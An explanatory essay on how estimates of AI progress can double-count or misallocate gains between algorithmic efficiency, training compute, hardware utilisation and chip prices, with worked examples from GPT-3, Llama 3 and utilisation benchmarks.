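# Double-counting in estimates of AI progress: separating algorithmic gains from more compute, better hardware use and cheaper chips

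## Effective compute and the two ways of miscounting it

Effective compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. A developer can get a better model by doing more arithmetic or by finding a method that needs less arithmetic for the same result, and effective compute puts both on one scale. Researchers use it to describe how fast AI has progressed and to forecast future progress.

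The product is right only when its factors measure separate things, and some improvements could count toward more than one factor. For example, software that keeps chips busier raises the amount of arithmetic a cluster performs, but engineers may also report it as a gain in efficiency. Double-counting means entering one gain in two factors, which makes the total too high. If a gain is entered only once but in the wrong factor, the total is still right but each factor's share is wrong, which is called misallocation.

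### From chips to training compute

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than one of 10²⁴.

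FLOP/s is a rate, the number of floating-point operations per second. A chip's specification gives its peak FLOP/s, the highest rate it can reach in a stated number format. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Training runs fall short of the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that goes into the operations the model's training needs. It tends to fall when a cluster grows and to recover as engineers tune the software.

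These quantities fit together in a formula that Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, give in nearly this form:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × training time × utilisation

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering language models' training data, reports every term for a small run. The developers used 128 H100s for about five days, or 15,632 chip-hours. Each chip averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s, 56% of the peak. Converting the hours to seconds and multiplying gives about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP.

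The same paper shows how easily utilisation can be paired with the wrong hardware speed. One engineering handbook estimates that an H100 can reach only 794.5 trillion FLOP/s in practice, even on pure matrix multiplication. Measured against that lower ceiling, utilisation in the same run is 70%. Either pair of figures gives the same training compute, but combining the 70% with the 989 trillion would overstate it by about a quarter.

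Training compute can also be estimated without hardware data, by counting the operations in one pass of the model over a training example and multiplying by the number of passes. Erdil and Besiroglu relied mainly on such counts. When they use the hardware formula and cannot derive the utilisation, they often assume 30%. If a run actually reached 45%, the formula gives only two thirds of its true training compute. The model then looks 1.5 times as efficient as it was, and better utilisation is miscounted as algorithmic progress.

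### Adding algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is the number of times fewer FLOP a method needs to reach a fixed performance than an earlier method did. Effective compute follows from it:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a 2023 method needed 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score and a newer one needs 10²⁴. The newer method has an algorithmic efficiency of 8 relative to 2023, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that uses it has an effective compute of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 standards. This figure depends on the reference date and on how data is treated, since better training text also lowers the FLOP needed. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) includes data improvements in the efficiency term and suspects that they make up most of it. Ho therefore prefers the name "software progress".

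Because the identity is a product, its growth factors multiply too. If training compute grows 3 times and efficiency 2 times, effective compute grows 6 times. A factor may also be smaller than one. Meta ran part of the training of its Llama 3 405B model on 8,192 chips at 430 trillion FLOP/s each, and another part on 16,384 chips at 380 trillion, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports. The number of chips doubled, utilisation shrank to 0.88 of its earlier value, and the cluster's useful rate therefore rose 1.77 times. (The larger configuration also handled much longer stretches of text, so cluster size need not explain the whole fall.)

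The research institute Epoch AI applied the same arithmetic to 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. In its median estimates, peak FLOP/s per chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. Multiplying these gives annual growth in training compute of 3.65 times, while a direct fit gives 4.17. Epoch attributes the difference to missing data, since many models lack a value for at least one variable. Utilisation rose by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year among the 22 models with figures, but Epoch left it out because the trend was too weak and too poorly measured.

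Logarithms turn such a product into a sum. In base 10, the three growth factors become 0.15, 0.23 and 0.18, which add up to 0.56 orders of magnitude a year. Shares of growth make sense only in this form. The number of chips accounts for 0.23 of the 0.56, or about 40% of the growth, which is how Epoch computes its percentages. A gain counted twice adds the same extra amount to the sum every year, so the error in the product compounds.

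### How the term came into use

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. A later OpenAI paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), estimated how much methods had improved as well. It measured the FLOP that later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months.

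Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute to combine this trend with the growth in compute. They imagined scaling up the models of 2012 to match the capabilities of 2018, using more compute, more parameters, enough extra data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Effective compute compares the FLOP this would have taken with the FLOP that the models of 2018 took. OpenAI's summary of the study likens the idea to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two trends to get a single total, in a part of the paper that they call more speculative than the rest.

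Hernandez and Brown's efficiency figure of 44 counts only operations, so it excludes gains from low-precision arithmetic and better utilisation. They list both omissions among the reasons why 44 may be too low. The omissions are an advantage for anyone who wants to multiply the figure by growth in compute, because the compute estimate can already include those gains.

Cost in dollars lacks this property because, according to the summary, it also reflects the underlying hardware, its utilisation and cloud infrastructure. The paper's example is ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015. Entrants in DawnBench, a public contest in fast and cheap training, cut the cost of reaching that model's accuracy by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than a year by the paper's account. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell by a factor of only 10 over four years.

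Erdil and Besiroglu applied the concept in a statistical model of image classifiers and estimated that better algorithms double effective compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Effective compute has since become a unit for forecasts too. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* starts from a median guess that one year of faster algorithmic research would add about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, and examines what abilities that would produce. For a forecast that large, it matters a good deal whether the factors that make up effective compute overlap.

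### Four conditions for multiplying

**The factors cover the same dates.** Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold gain up to 2019, but their compute series ended in 2018, so they used the 25-fold gain that the best design of 2018 had reached. A mismatch in dates is harder to see in annual rates. Epoch found that chip performance grew by a factor of 1.4 a year in data starting in 2018 and 1.6 a year in data starting in 2017. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 5 and 10.

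An efficiency gain and the growth it multiplies must use the same unit of input. A gain in FLOP should multiply growth in FLOP, a gain in chip-hours should multiply growth in chip-hours, and a gain per dollar should multiply growth in spending. An analyst could correctly multiply the 184-fold fall in cost by growth in a training budget. Multiplying it by growth in training compute would count cheaper hardware twice, because cheaper hardware both lets a developer buy more FLOP and lowers the cost of reaching the target.

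**No gain should be counted twice.** Matching units help but do not guarantee this, because the people who supply the figures may classify gains differently. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects such an overlap in a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Amodei included better ways of running a model on the hardware among these gains. Byrnes argues that some of this work only restores utilisation after a company buys more chips, or makes a new chip's low-bit arithmetic usable, and that an outside analyst will already have counted both as growth in compute. Byrnes, who has never trained a large language model, acknowledges that he is guessing at what Amodei meant, but this kind of double-counting can occur even if his guess is wrong.

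**The identity assumes that the size of each factor does not depend on the others.** It treats algorithmic efficiency as a single number that applies at every scale, but some methods give larger gains in larger runs, so the number varies with the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, using better methods. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the efficiency gain at the larger scale is 3.3×. If the company had used its 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gain of 2.5×.

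The efficiency gains of 3.3 times and 2.5 times are both correct, but for different questions. Multiplying the 3-times growth in compute by 3.3 gives the true total of 10, whereas multiplying it by 2.5 gives only 7.5. To forecast what better methods would bring with compute held fixed, the right figure is 2.5, and a forecaster who uses 3.3 will expect too much.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites an estimate that over ten years algorithms added more than four orders of magnitude to effective compute and raw compute added seven, for a total of more than eleven. However, the paper's experiments suggest that gains which hold at every scale are only a minor share of the algorithmic part. If so, most of the algorithmic gain would not have appeared without the increase in raw compute.

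### One gain, entered twice or in the wrong place

A hypothetical laboratory shows how the two errors differ. In one year it doubles its number of chips, raises utilisation from 40% to 50%, and adopts a method that halves the FLOP needed for a given performance. The type of chip, the number format and the length of the run stay the same. Training compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency doubles, so effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 × 2 = 5.

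| Account | Compute factor | "Algorithmic" factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Double-counting | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Misallocation | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |

An analyst can double-count even when every figure is correct. For example, the analyst might take the growth in training compute from the laboratory's published FLOP figures, then multiply it by 2.5 because the laboratory's engineers report that matching last year's performance now takes 2.5 times fewer chip-hours. Both figures include the gain from better hardware utilisation, so the product is too high by a factor of 1.25.

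In the misallocated account, the analyst counts chips instead of FLOP. The total is still correct, and the figure of 2.5 is a sound measure of efficiency per chip-hour, but the analyst wrongly calls it algorithmic. On the logarithmic scale, this makes algorithms appear to have supplied 57% of the growth instead of 43%.

Double-counting inflates a forecast of total effective compute. If it overstated growth by a factor of 1.25 each year, the forecast after four years would be too high by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. Misallocating gains among their sources doesn't affect this forecast as long as all the trends continue together.

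The case is different for a forecaster who asks what happens if the supply of chips stops growing. This forecaster removes the growth in chips and keeps the "algorithmic" factor, which is 2.5 a year in both faulty accounts. Over four years that gives a 39-fold gain, while the method improvements alone would give a 16-fold gain. Better utilisation could add to this, but it is already at 50% and cannot pass 100%, so it can at most double the gain to 32-fold.

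## Algorithmic efficiency: a different number for FLOP, chip-hours and dollars

Developers rarely retrain an old model with new methods to see how much compute they would save, so researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from existing models. They estimate how much growth in compute contributed to the improvement in models over time, and attribute the rest to better methods. The result depends on the statistical model and on whether researchers measure inputs in FLOP, chip-hours or dollars.

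### Fitting a scaling law to old models

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, and covers 2012 to 2023. It builds on a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from the size of the model and the amount of its training text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The second and third terms are the errors from limited model size and limited data, and they shrink as N and D grow, respectively. The constants α and β set how fast these terms shrink, and A and B set their size. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited number of parameters and unlimited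 data.

Ho and colleagues (2024) added time to this law. They assumed that better methods shrink both error terms by a constant percentage each year, even when N and D stay the same:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference year, e is the base of natural logarithms, and a and b are the yearly rates of progress for the two terms.

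These rates imply savings in compute. One year of progress multiplies the first error term by e^(−a). Making the model larger by a factor of e^(a/α) would have the same effect, so the effective number of parameters doubles every (α/a) × ln 2 years. Effective data doubles every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Training compute is about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

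The team collected over 400 language models tested on two sets of Wikipedia text or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection. Only 231 had all the necessary information. The main analysis uses at most three models from any one paper, which removes about 50 more. The team then compared around 90 versions of the equation by checking how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The version they chose drops E, which the data were not enough to estimate reliably.

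By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means models needed 2.7 times less compute each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. Pooling the ten best versions of the equation gives a halving time of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The later conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* also widens the main interval, to around 2 to 22 months, or 1.5 to 64 times less compute each year.

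The central rate looks less reliable over long periods. Extended from 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold saving, but the dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. The fit also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, a lead author of the study, conceded in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that Whitfill's argument is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

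Another difficulty is that compute and methods improved together. Large models tend to be recent and to use recent methods, so the data alone give little basis for dividing the credit. (Ho and colleagues did attempt a division, and attributed 60–95% of the performance gains to more compute and data.)

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Predicting Wikipedia text is quite different from what people now use models for. On benchmarks of more practical skills, models often reach top scores within a year or two, too soon to show a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

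The scale uses no information about compute or dates, so the team could relate it to compute afterwards:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability, and F is its training compute in FLOP. The slope k is how much capability rises with extra compute. The term b represents the quality of the algorithms and data, so progress in methods raises b.

To separate k from b, the team compared models within Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families. Models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so the team could estimate k from the differences in capability between them, which gave an average of 0.168. With that slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Matching that rise through compute alone would have required multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The central estimate is therefore that the FLOP needed for a given capability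 fell by a factor of 6 each year.

Other figures allow a rough check. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year in total, which leaves about 0.25 for extra compute. At the same slope, compute would have to grow by a factor of 4.5 a year to produce that gain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth at a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020. The agreement is encouraging, although the rates come from different sets of models.

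The estimate is very sensitive to k, because k appears in an exponent. LLaMA 2 alone gives a slope of 0.20 and a 4-fold gain per year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a slope of 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. The full range is 1 to 50. If the team instead follows the models with the highest b at each date, which are not always the most capable ones, the central estimate rises to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. All these figures assume that methods bring the same gain at every scale of compute, which the team lacked the data to test.

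A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability and track how much compute successive models used to reach it. This needs no estimate of k, but few models sit at any one level, so chance differences between them can dominate the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this is a fivefold efficiency gain in one month, which compounds to a factor of 244 million over a year.

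Anson Ho surveyed these estimates and, in February 2026, gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is Ho's own view, not an official Epoch AI figure. It covers all training compute, including post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, the first stage, and measured loss instead of benchmark scores. The difference between its 2.7 and Ho's 10 is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up.

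### Why the estimate is a residual

None of these methods measures algorithmic improvement directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares them to a technique economists use to measure technical progress. In the 1950s, Robert Solow took the growth of a country's output and subtracted the part explained by growth in capital and labour. The remainder is now called the Solow residual. If output grows by 5% and capital and labour explain 3 percentage points, the residual is 2 points. But if the statistics have missed new machines that account for one of those 2 points, that point will be wrongly counted as technical progress.

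Estimates of algorithmic efficiency have the same weakness, since anything that raises capability but is missing from the compute series is counted in the residual. Better training data is probably the largest such item. Ho and colleagues (2024) note that their model cannot separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text, so their estimate includes both.

Efficiency estimates can also omit some of the compute behind a model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and needed 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. An analyst who counts only the small model's training will find a 33-fold gain in efficiency, even though the small model could not exist without the large one. Ho and colleagues (2025) removed distilled models from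 their data for this reason, but outsiders cannot always tell which models were distilled.

The compute figures may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues say data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so recent estimates rely more on guesses about chips, training time and utilisation.

An error of this kind does not always distort the total. Suppose capability improves as much as it would have from a 12-fold increase in compute alone. The compute series shows threefold growth, which leaves a residual of 4, but compute actually grew fourfold and better methods contributed a factor of 3. Multiplying the residual by the recorded growth still gives the correct total of 12, although it credits part of the gain from compute to better methods. But if someone later corrects the series to show fourfold growth and an analyst multiplies that by the old residual of 4, the total becomes 16, because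 both factors now include the previously unrecorded compute. Correcting a compute series therefore requires recalculating the residual.

### Efficiency per FLOP, per chip-hour and per dollar

Even with perfect data, an efficiency gain has a different size in each unit. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists three published rates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, which are similar only by coincidence because they measure different things. The first, from the 2024 study, counts FLOP. The second, Amodei's guess of fourfold progress a year, also includes better use of the hardware. The third concerns the cost of using a finished model rather than training one.

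Measuring efficiency per FLOP leaves out utilisation. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up a central step in language models by reducing the traffic between a chip's processors and its memory. The original version made some training setups three times faster, by Byrnes's account, but the model still needs essentially the same arithmetic, so its efficiency per FLOP hardly changes. The equation in the 2024 study cannot capture such a gain because it contains only parameters, tokens and dates. A number format that lets a chip work faster doesn't change the FLOP count either, since a multiplication counts as one operation whether it uses 16 bits or 4.

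An efficiency gain per FLOP may be multiplied by growth in training compute, which already contains both of these gains.

**Per chip-hour.** Chip-hour efficiency compares the hours that two methods need on equivalent chips. It includes the gains that a FLOP count leaves out:

chip-hour efficiency = algorithmic efficiency × gain in utilisation × gain from number format

The last factor is the rise in peak FLOP/s when the same chip switches to a faster number format. Contests on fixed hardware measure this kind of efficiency. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. In 2024 they gained 9% in speed just by installing a newer version of PyTorch, their software library. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the falling cost of training in this contest to measure algorithmic progress, but a good part of the fall could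 come from such engineering.

Chip-hour efficiency should be paired with growth in equivalent chip-hours, defined as the number of chips multiplied by their training time and by their peak speed in one fixed number format. Including utilisation in this series would double-count it, because the efficiency figure already contains it.

The units can shift within a single paper. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability. Their example, however, uses training time. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better utilisation reduces training time, and so do faster chips unless the comparison uses the same hardware throughout. Multiplying 700 by growth in FLOP could count both gains twice.

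**Per dollar.** A measure in dollars includes all of this plus the price of hardware. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source project, beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 benchmarks after about three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73. Karpathy attributes this roughly 600-fold fall in cost over seven years to better hardware, software, algorithms and data.

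These are rental prices, so they also include the profit margins of chip makers and cloud companies. If a cloud company cut its margin, the cost of matching GPT-2 would fall without any change in chips or methods.

Byrnes roughly splits the factor of 600 into 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimising the software for the hardware, and 8 from better data. The split is a guess, but it shows how much the gain between the same two models can differ when measured in FLOP, chip-hours or dollars.

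| Unit of the efficiency gain | Gains included | Seven-year total | Per year | Multiply by growth in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Algorithms and data | 40 | 1.7 | Training compute |
| Chip-hour | The above, plus utilisation and number format | 100 | 1.9 | Equivalent chip-hours |
| Dollar | The above, plus chip prices and margins | 600 | 2.5 | Spending |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models grows 5 times a year and the cost of training 3.5 times. With the yearly rates in the table, the matched products nearly agree: 5 × 1.7 is 8.5, and 3.5 × 2.5 is about 8.8. Multiplying growth in compute by the gain per dollar gives 5 × 2.5, or 12.5, because cheaper hardware has entered twice. (A $73 training run says little about efficiency at the frontier, so only the comparison between the products matters here.)

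The unit of a compute series is not always obvious. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplies growth in spending of about 2.6 times a year by growth in FLOP per dollar of about 1.35 times, and gets growth in compute of 3.5 times. A series like this starts from dollars but already includes the fall in hardware prices, so combining it with an efficiency gain per dollar would count that fall twice. If the FLOP per dollar come from chip specifications, the series measures the chips' peak capacity and leaves out changes in utilisation. It should then be combined with efficiency per chip-hour, provided the specifications all refer to the same number format.

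### Retraining GPT-3

A forum estimate from around the start of 2024 measures the same efficiency gain in both FLOP and chip-hours. It estimates what OpenAI would have needed at that time to train a model as good as GPT-3, its 2020 language model. OpenAI trained the original on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days, using 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP at a utilisation of only 19.6%.

The estimate combines several gains, each with its own probability distribution. The central values are 2.5 for refinements of the model's architecture and training recipe, 2.5 for a design that activates only part of the model for each token, and 3 for a better balance between model size and data. Better data adds a factor of 2.2, and methods that OpenAI had not published add 3.5. Together they give a median of about 170 times fewer FLOP. Better utilisation and lower-precision number formats contribute roughly another 2.5,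 which brings the saving in hardware to about 413 times. (The medians do not multiply exactly, because they come from sampling the distributions.)

Hardware use is measured here in hours on equivalent chips. An H100 has 7.9 times the peak 16-bit throughput of a V100, so one H100-hour counts as 7.9 V100-hours, and 1,264 H100s are equivalent to the original 10,000 V100s. They would finish the job in under an hour, according to the estimate.

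Nobody carried out this training run, and the factor for unpublished methods is largely guesswork, so the uncertainty is wide, with a 27% chance that the hardware saving exceeds 1,000-fold. The example is still useful because the figures 170 and 413 rest on the same assumptions and differ only in the unit.

The same source puts the growth in resources from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 68 times in FLOP and 40 times in equivalent chip-hours. FLOP grew 1.7 times more than chip-hours because OpenAI used its chips better, with utilisation reportedly reaching about 34% for GPT-4. There are four ways to combine the two growth figures with the two efficiency figures:

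| Growth in resources | × 170 (efficiency per FLOP) | × 413 (efficiency per chip-hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 68 (FLOP) | about 11,600 | about 28,000 |
| 40 (chip-hours) | 6,800 | about 16,500 |

Multiplying 68 by 413 gives about 28,000, which is 2.4 times the matched product of 68 and 170. Better utilisation raised the FLOP that OpenAI got from its chips and lowered the chip-hours needed to match GPT-3, so the larger product counts it twice. The opposite mistake, multiplying 40 by 170, omits utilisation and gives a total that is too low.

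The two matched products, 11,600 and 16,500, would agree if all the figures covered the same period. But the resource figures end with GPT-4, released in March 2023, while the efficiency figures run to about the start of 2024 and are based on an assumed 2.4-fold improvement in hardware use instead of 1.7-fold. So none of the four products measures the growth in effective compute between two real models, and the example illustrates only the rule about units.

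## Utilisation: its fall when a cluster grows and its later recovery

OpenAI used a larger share of its chips' capacity when training GPT-4 than GPT-3, but utilisation rarely rises smoothly. It usually drops when a developer moves training to a larger cluster or a newer type of chip, and engineers then spend months restoring it. The recovery is a real gain, but it is easy to count twice by adding it to a comparison between the old cluster and the fully tuned new one, which already includes it.

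### Calculating utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, divides the operations that training needs each second by the most that the chips could perform:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Engineers measure the tokens per second and derive the FLOP per token from the model's design. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when a token passes forward through the model. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much, so the total is 6 operations per parameter. Attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, adds a term that grows with the length of the text. In the notation of *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), the sum is:

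FLOP per token = 6N + 12 × L × H × Q × T

N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in a layer, Q the size of each head, and T the number of tokens in a sequence.

For example, *MegaScale* (2024), a paper on ByteDance's training system, reports a test in which 12,288 of Nvidia's A100 chips ran the Megatron-LM training software on a model of GPT-3's size and processed 1,466,800 tokens per second. The model has 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a width (H × Q) of 12,288, coincidentally the same as the number of chips. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the two terms are 1.05 × 10¹² and 0.03 × 10¹², or 1.08 × 10¹² FLOP per token. Multiplying by the tokens per second gives 1.58 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The chips' combined peak is 12,288 × 312 trillion, or 3.83 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the MFU is 41%.

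Many monitoring tools display a different quantity, also called GPU utilisation, which can stay high while a chip waits for data from its memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that MFU drops in that situation because the model is processing fewer tokens.

### Why utilisation falls

The same test on 8,192 chips gave an MFU of 43.3%. Going from 8,192 to 12,288 chips multiplied the hardware by 1.5 and the MFU by 0.95, so tokens per second rose by a factor of 1.43. ByteDance's own software was faster, but its MFU also fell, from 59.1% on 3,072 chips to 55.2% on 12,288.

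Communication explains much of the loss. Each chip processes part of a batch, the text used for one update of the model's parameters, and the chips then exchange their results. The batch stayed the same size in these tests, so each chip in a larger cluster had less to calculate between exchanges. Developers can enlarge the batch along with the cluster, but only up to a point, because very large batches make learning less effective. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, one common method has a communication overhead of roughly 10–15% with 64 chips, and scattering a job across random machines in a 512-chip cluster can slow it down two- to threefold.

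Chips also wait for each other when a model is too big for one machine. Developers split the layers into stages on different chips and pass small portions of the batch, called micro-batches, from one stage to the next as on an assembly line. The later stages have nothing to do at the start, and the earlier ones run out of work first. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes these gaps, known as bubbles, as a major efficiency concern. With p stages and m micro-batches, the simplest schedule gives:

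idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

A pipeline with eight stages and 32 micro-batches leaves its chips idle 18% of the time. If a developer then buys four times as many chips and runs four times as many copies of this pipeline, but keeps the total batch size the same, each pipeline gets only 8 micro-batches and the idle share rises to 47%. The extra idle time alone would reduce an MFU of 40% to 26%.

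Engineers can shrink the bubbles by giving each chip several small, separate slices of the model. ByteDance used six slices per chip for its 175-billion-parameter runs. In the example, six slices would cut the idle share to about 13%, although the chips would need to communicate more often. Other remedies include sending results while the next calculation runs, placing a job on neighbouring machines, and writing faster kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on a chip.

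Some remedies change the model itself. The ByteDance team raised MFU by 5.6 points with two such changes. One was sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each token can attend. A change like this can also alter the model's quality and its FLOP per token, so it may affect both algorithmic efficiency and utilisation.

Larger clusters break down more often. Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,000 chips had hundreds of unexpected interruptions, most of them due to hardware, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). An MFU measured only while the job is running leaves out the time lost to these interruptions, so multiplying it by the calendar length of the run overstates training compute.

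New chips are also hard to use well at first, because engineers have had little time to write good kernels for them. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in August 2025 that no developer had yet completed a large training run on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system (Patel and Nishball, 2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*). The system's software was still maturing, and the copper connections between its chips were unreliable. Connecting separate sites can also be difficult. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to others, and then rented the site to Anthropic.

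Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, creates another kind of waiting because attempts take very different amounts of time. In the run that the company Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the median attempt took about 12 minutes, but roughly one training step in five included an attempt of more than six hours. Reflection therefore let training continue while slow attempts were still in progress. *ThunderSync* (2026) notes that overlapping training with attempts in this way can raise the MFU of the training chips even if their kernels run no faster. However, Reflection's model learned from tokens that were on average five updates old. If a model learns less from old tokens, the loss of algorithmic efficiency offsets part of the gain in utilisation.

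### Gains from software on the same chips

Patel and Nishball's benchmarks show how much utilisation engineers can recover without new hardware. They track the training speed of GPT-3 175B on 128 H100s in Nvidia's own cluster, using successive versions of Nvidia's software from January to December 2024. MFU rose from 34% to 54% in BF16, a factor of 1.59, and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8, which has twice the peak throughput, a factor of 1.34. They credit better kernels and communication routines that occupy fewer of each chip's processors, among other improvements. At $1.42 per chip-hour, the cost of training on GPT-3's original 300 billion tokens in FP8 fell from $218,000 to $162,000.

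The model and the number of tokens stayed the same, so the whole gain belongs to utilisation and none of it to algorithmic efficiency.

Utilisation fell much less with cluster size in tests that enlarged the batch in proportion to the number of chips. This kept the work per chip constant, which the ByteDance tests did not do. MFU for Llama 3 405B stayed near 54% in BF16 and 43% in FP8 as the number of H100s rose from 576 to 2,304. For the smaller Llama 3 70B, an increase from 64 chips to 2,048 lowered MFU from 54.5% to 53.7% in BF16 and from 38.1% to 35.5% in FP8. Even the largest of these tests used far fewer chips than a frontier cluster has. Meta trained the 405B model on 16,000 H100s and reached an MFU of 41%.

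Two studies cover larger clusters, of up to about 12,000 processors. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that training on the Aurora supercomputer kept about 90% of its original speed per processor after a 32-fold expansion, again with a growing batch. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) describes a training system that averaged 32.9% MFU between 128 and 12,288 chips, with no loss of performance at the largest size. A well-tuned system can thus grow many times larger and lose perhaps a tenth of its utilisation. Larger drops probably occur because engineers have not yet adapted the software or because the batch cannot grow.

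### Fleet averages and faulty counts

Everyday utilisation falls well short of what specialists achieve in benchmarks. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found an average training MFU of about 20% over two weeks in a group of large clusters inside Nvidia. They consider 35–50% healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU, so the average for the whole fleet could be higher or lower.

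The team then built a measure that doesn't rely on such reports. Counters on each chip record the fraction of clock cycles in which its matrix-multiplication units are active. Multiplying this fraction by the ratio of the chip's clock speed to its maximum gives an estimate of utilisation. Across 608 training jobs, each using between 8 and 5,888 H100s, reported MFU averaged 25.1% and the hardware estimate averaged 25.0%.

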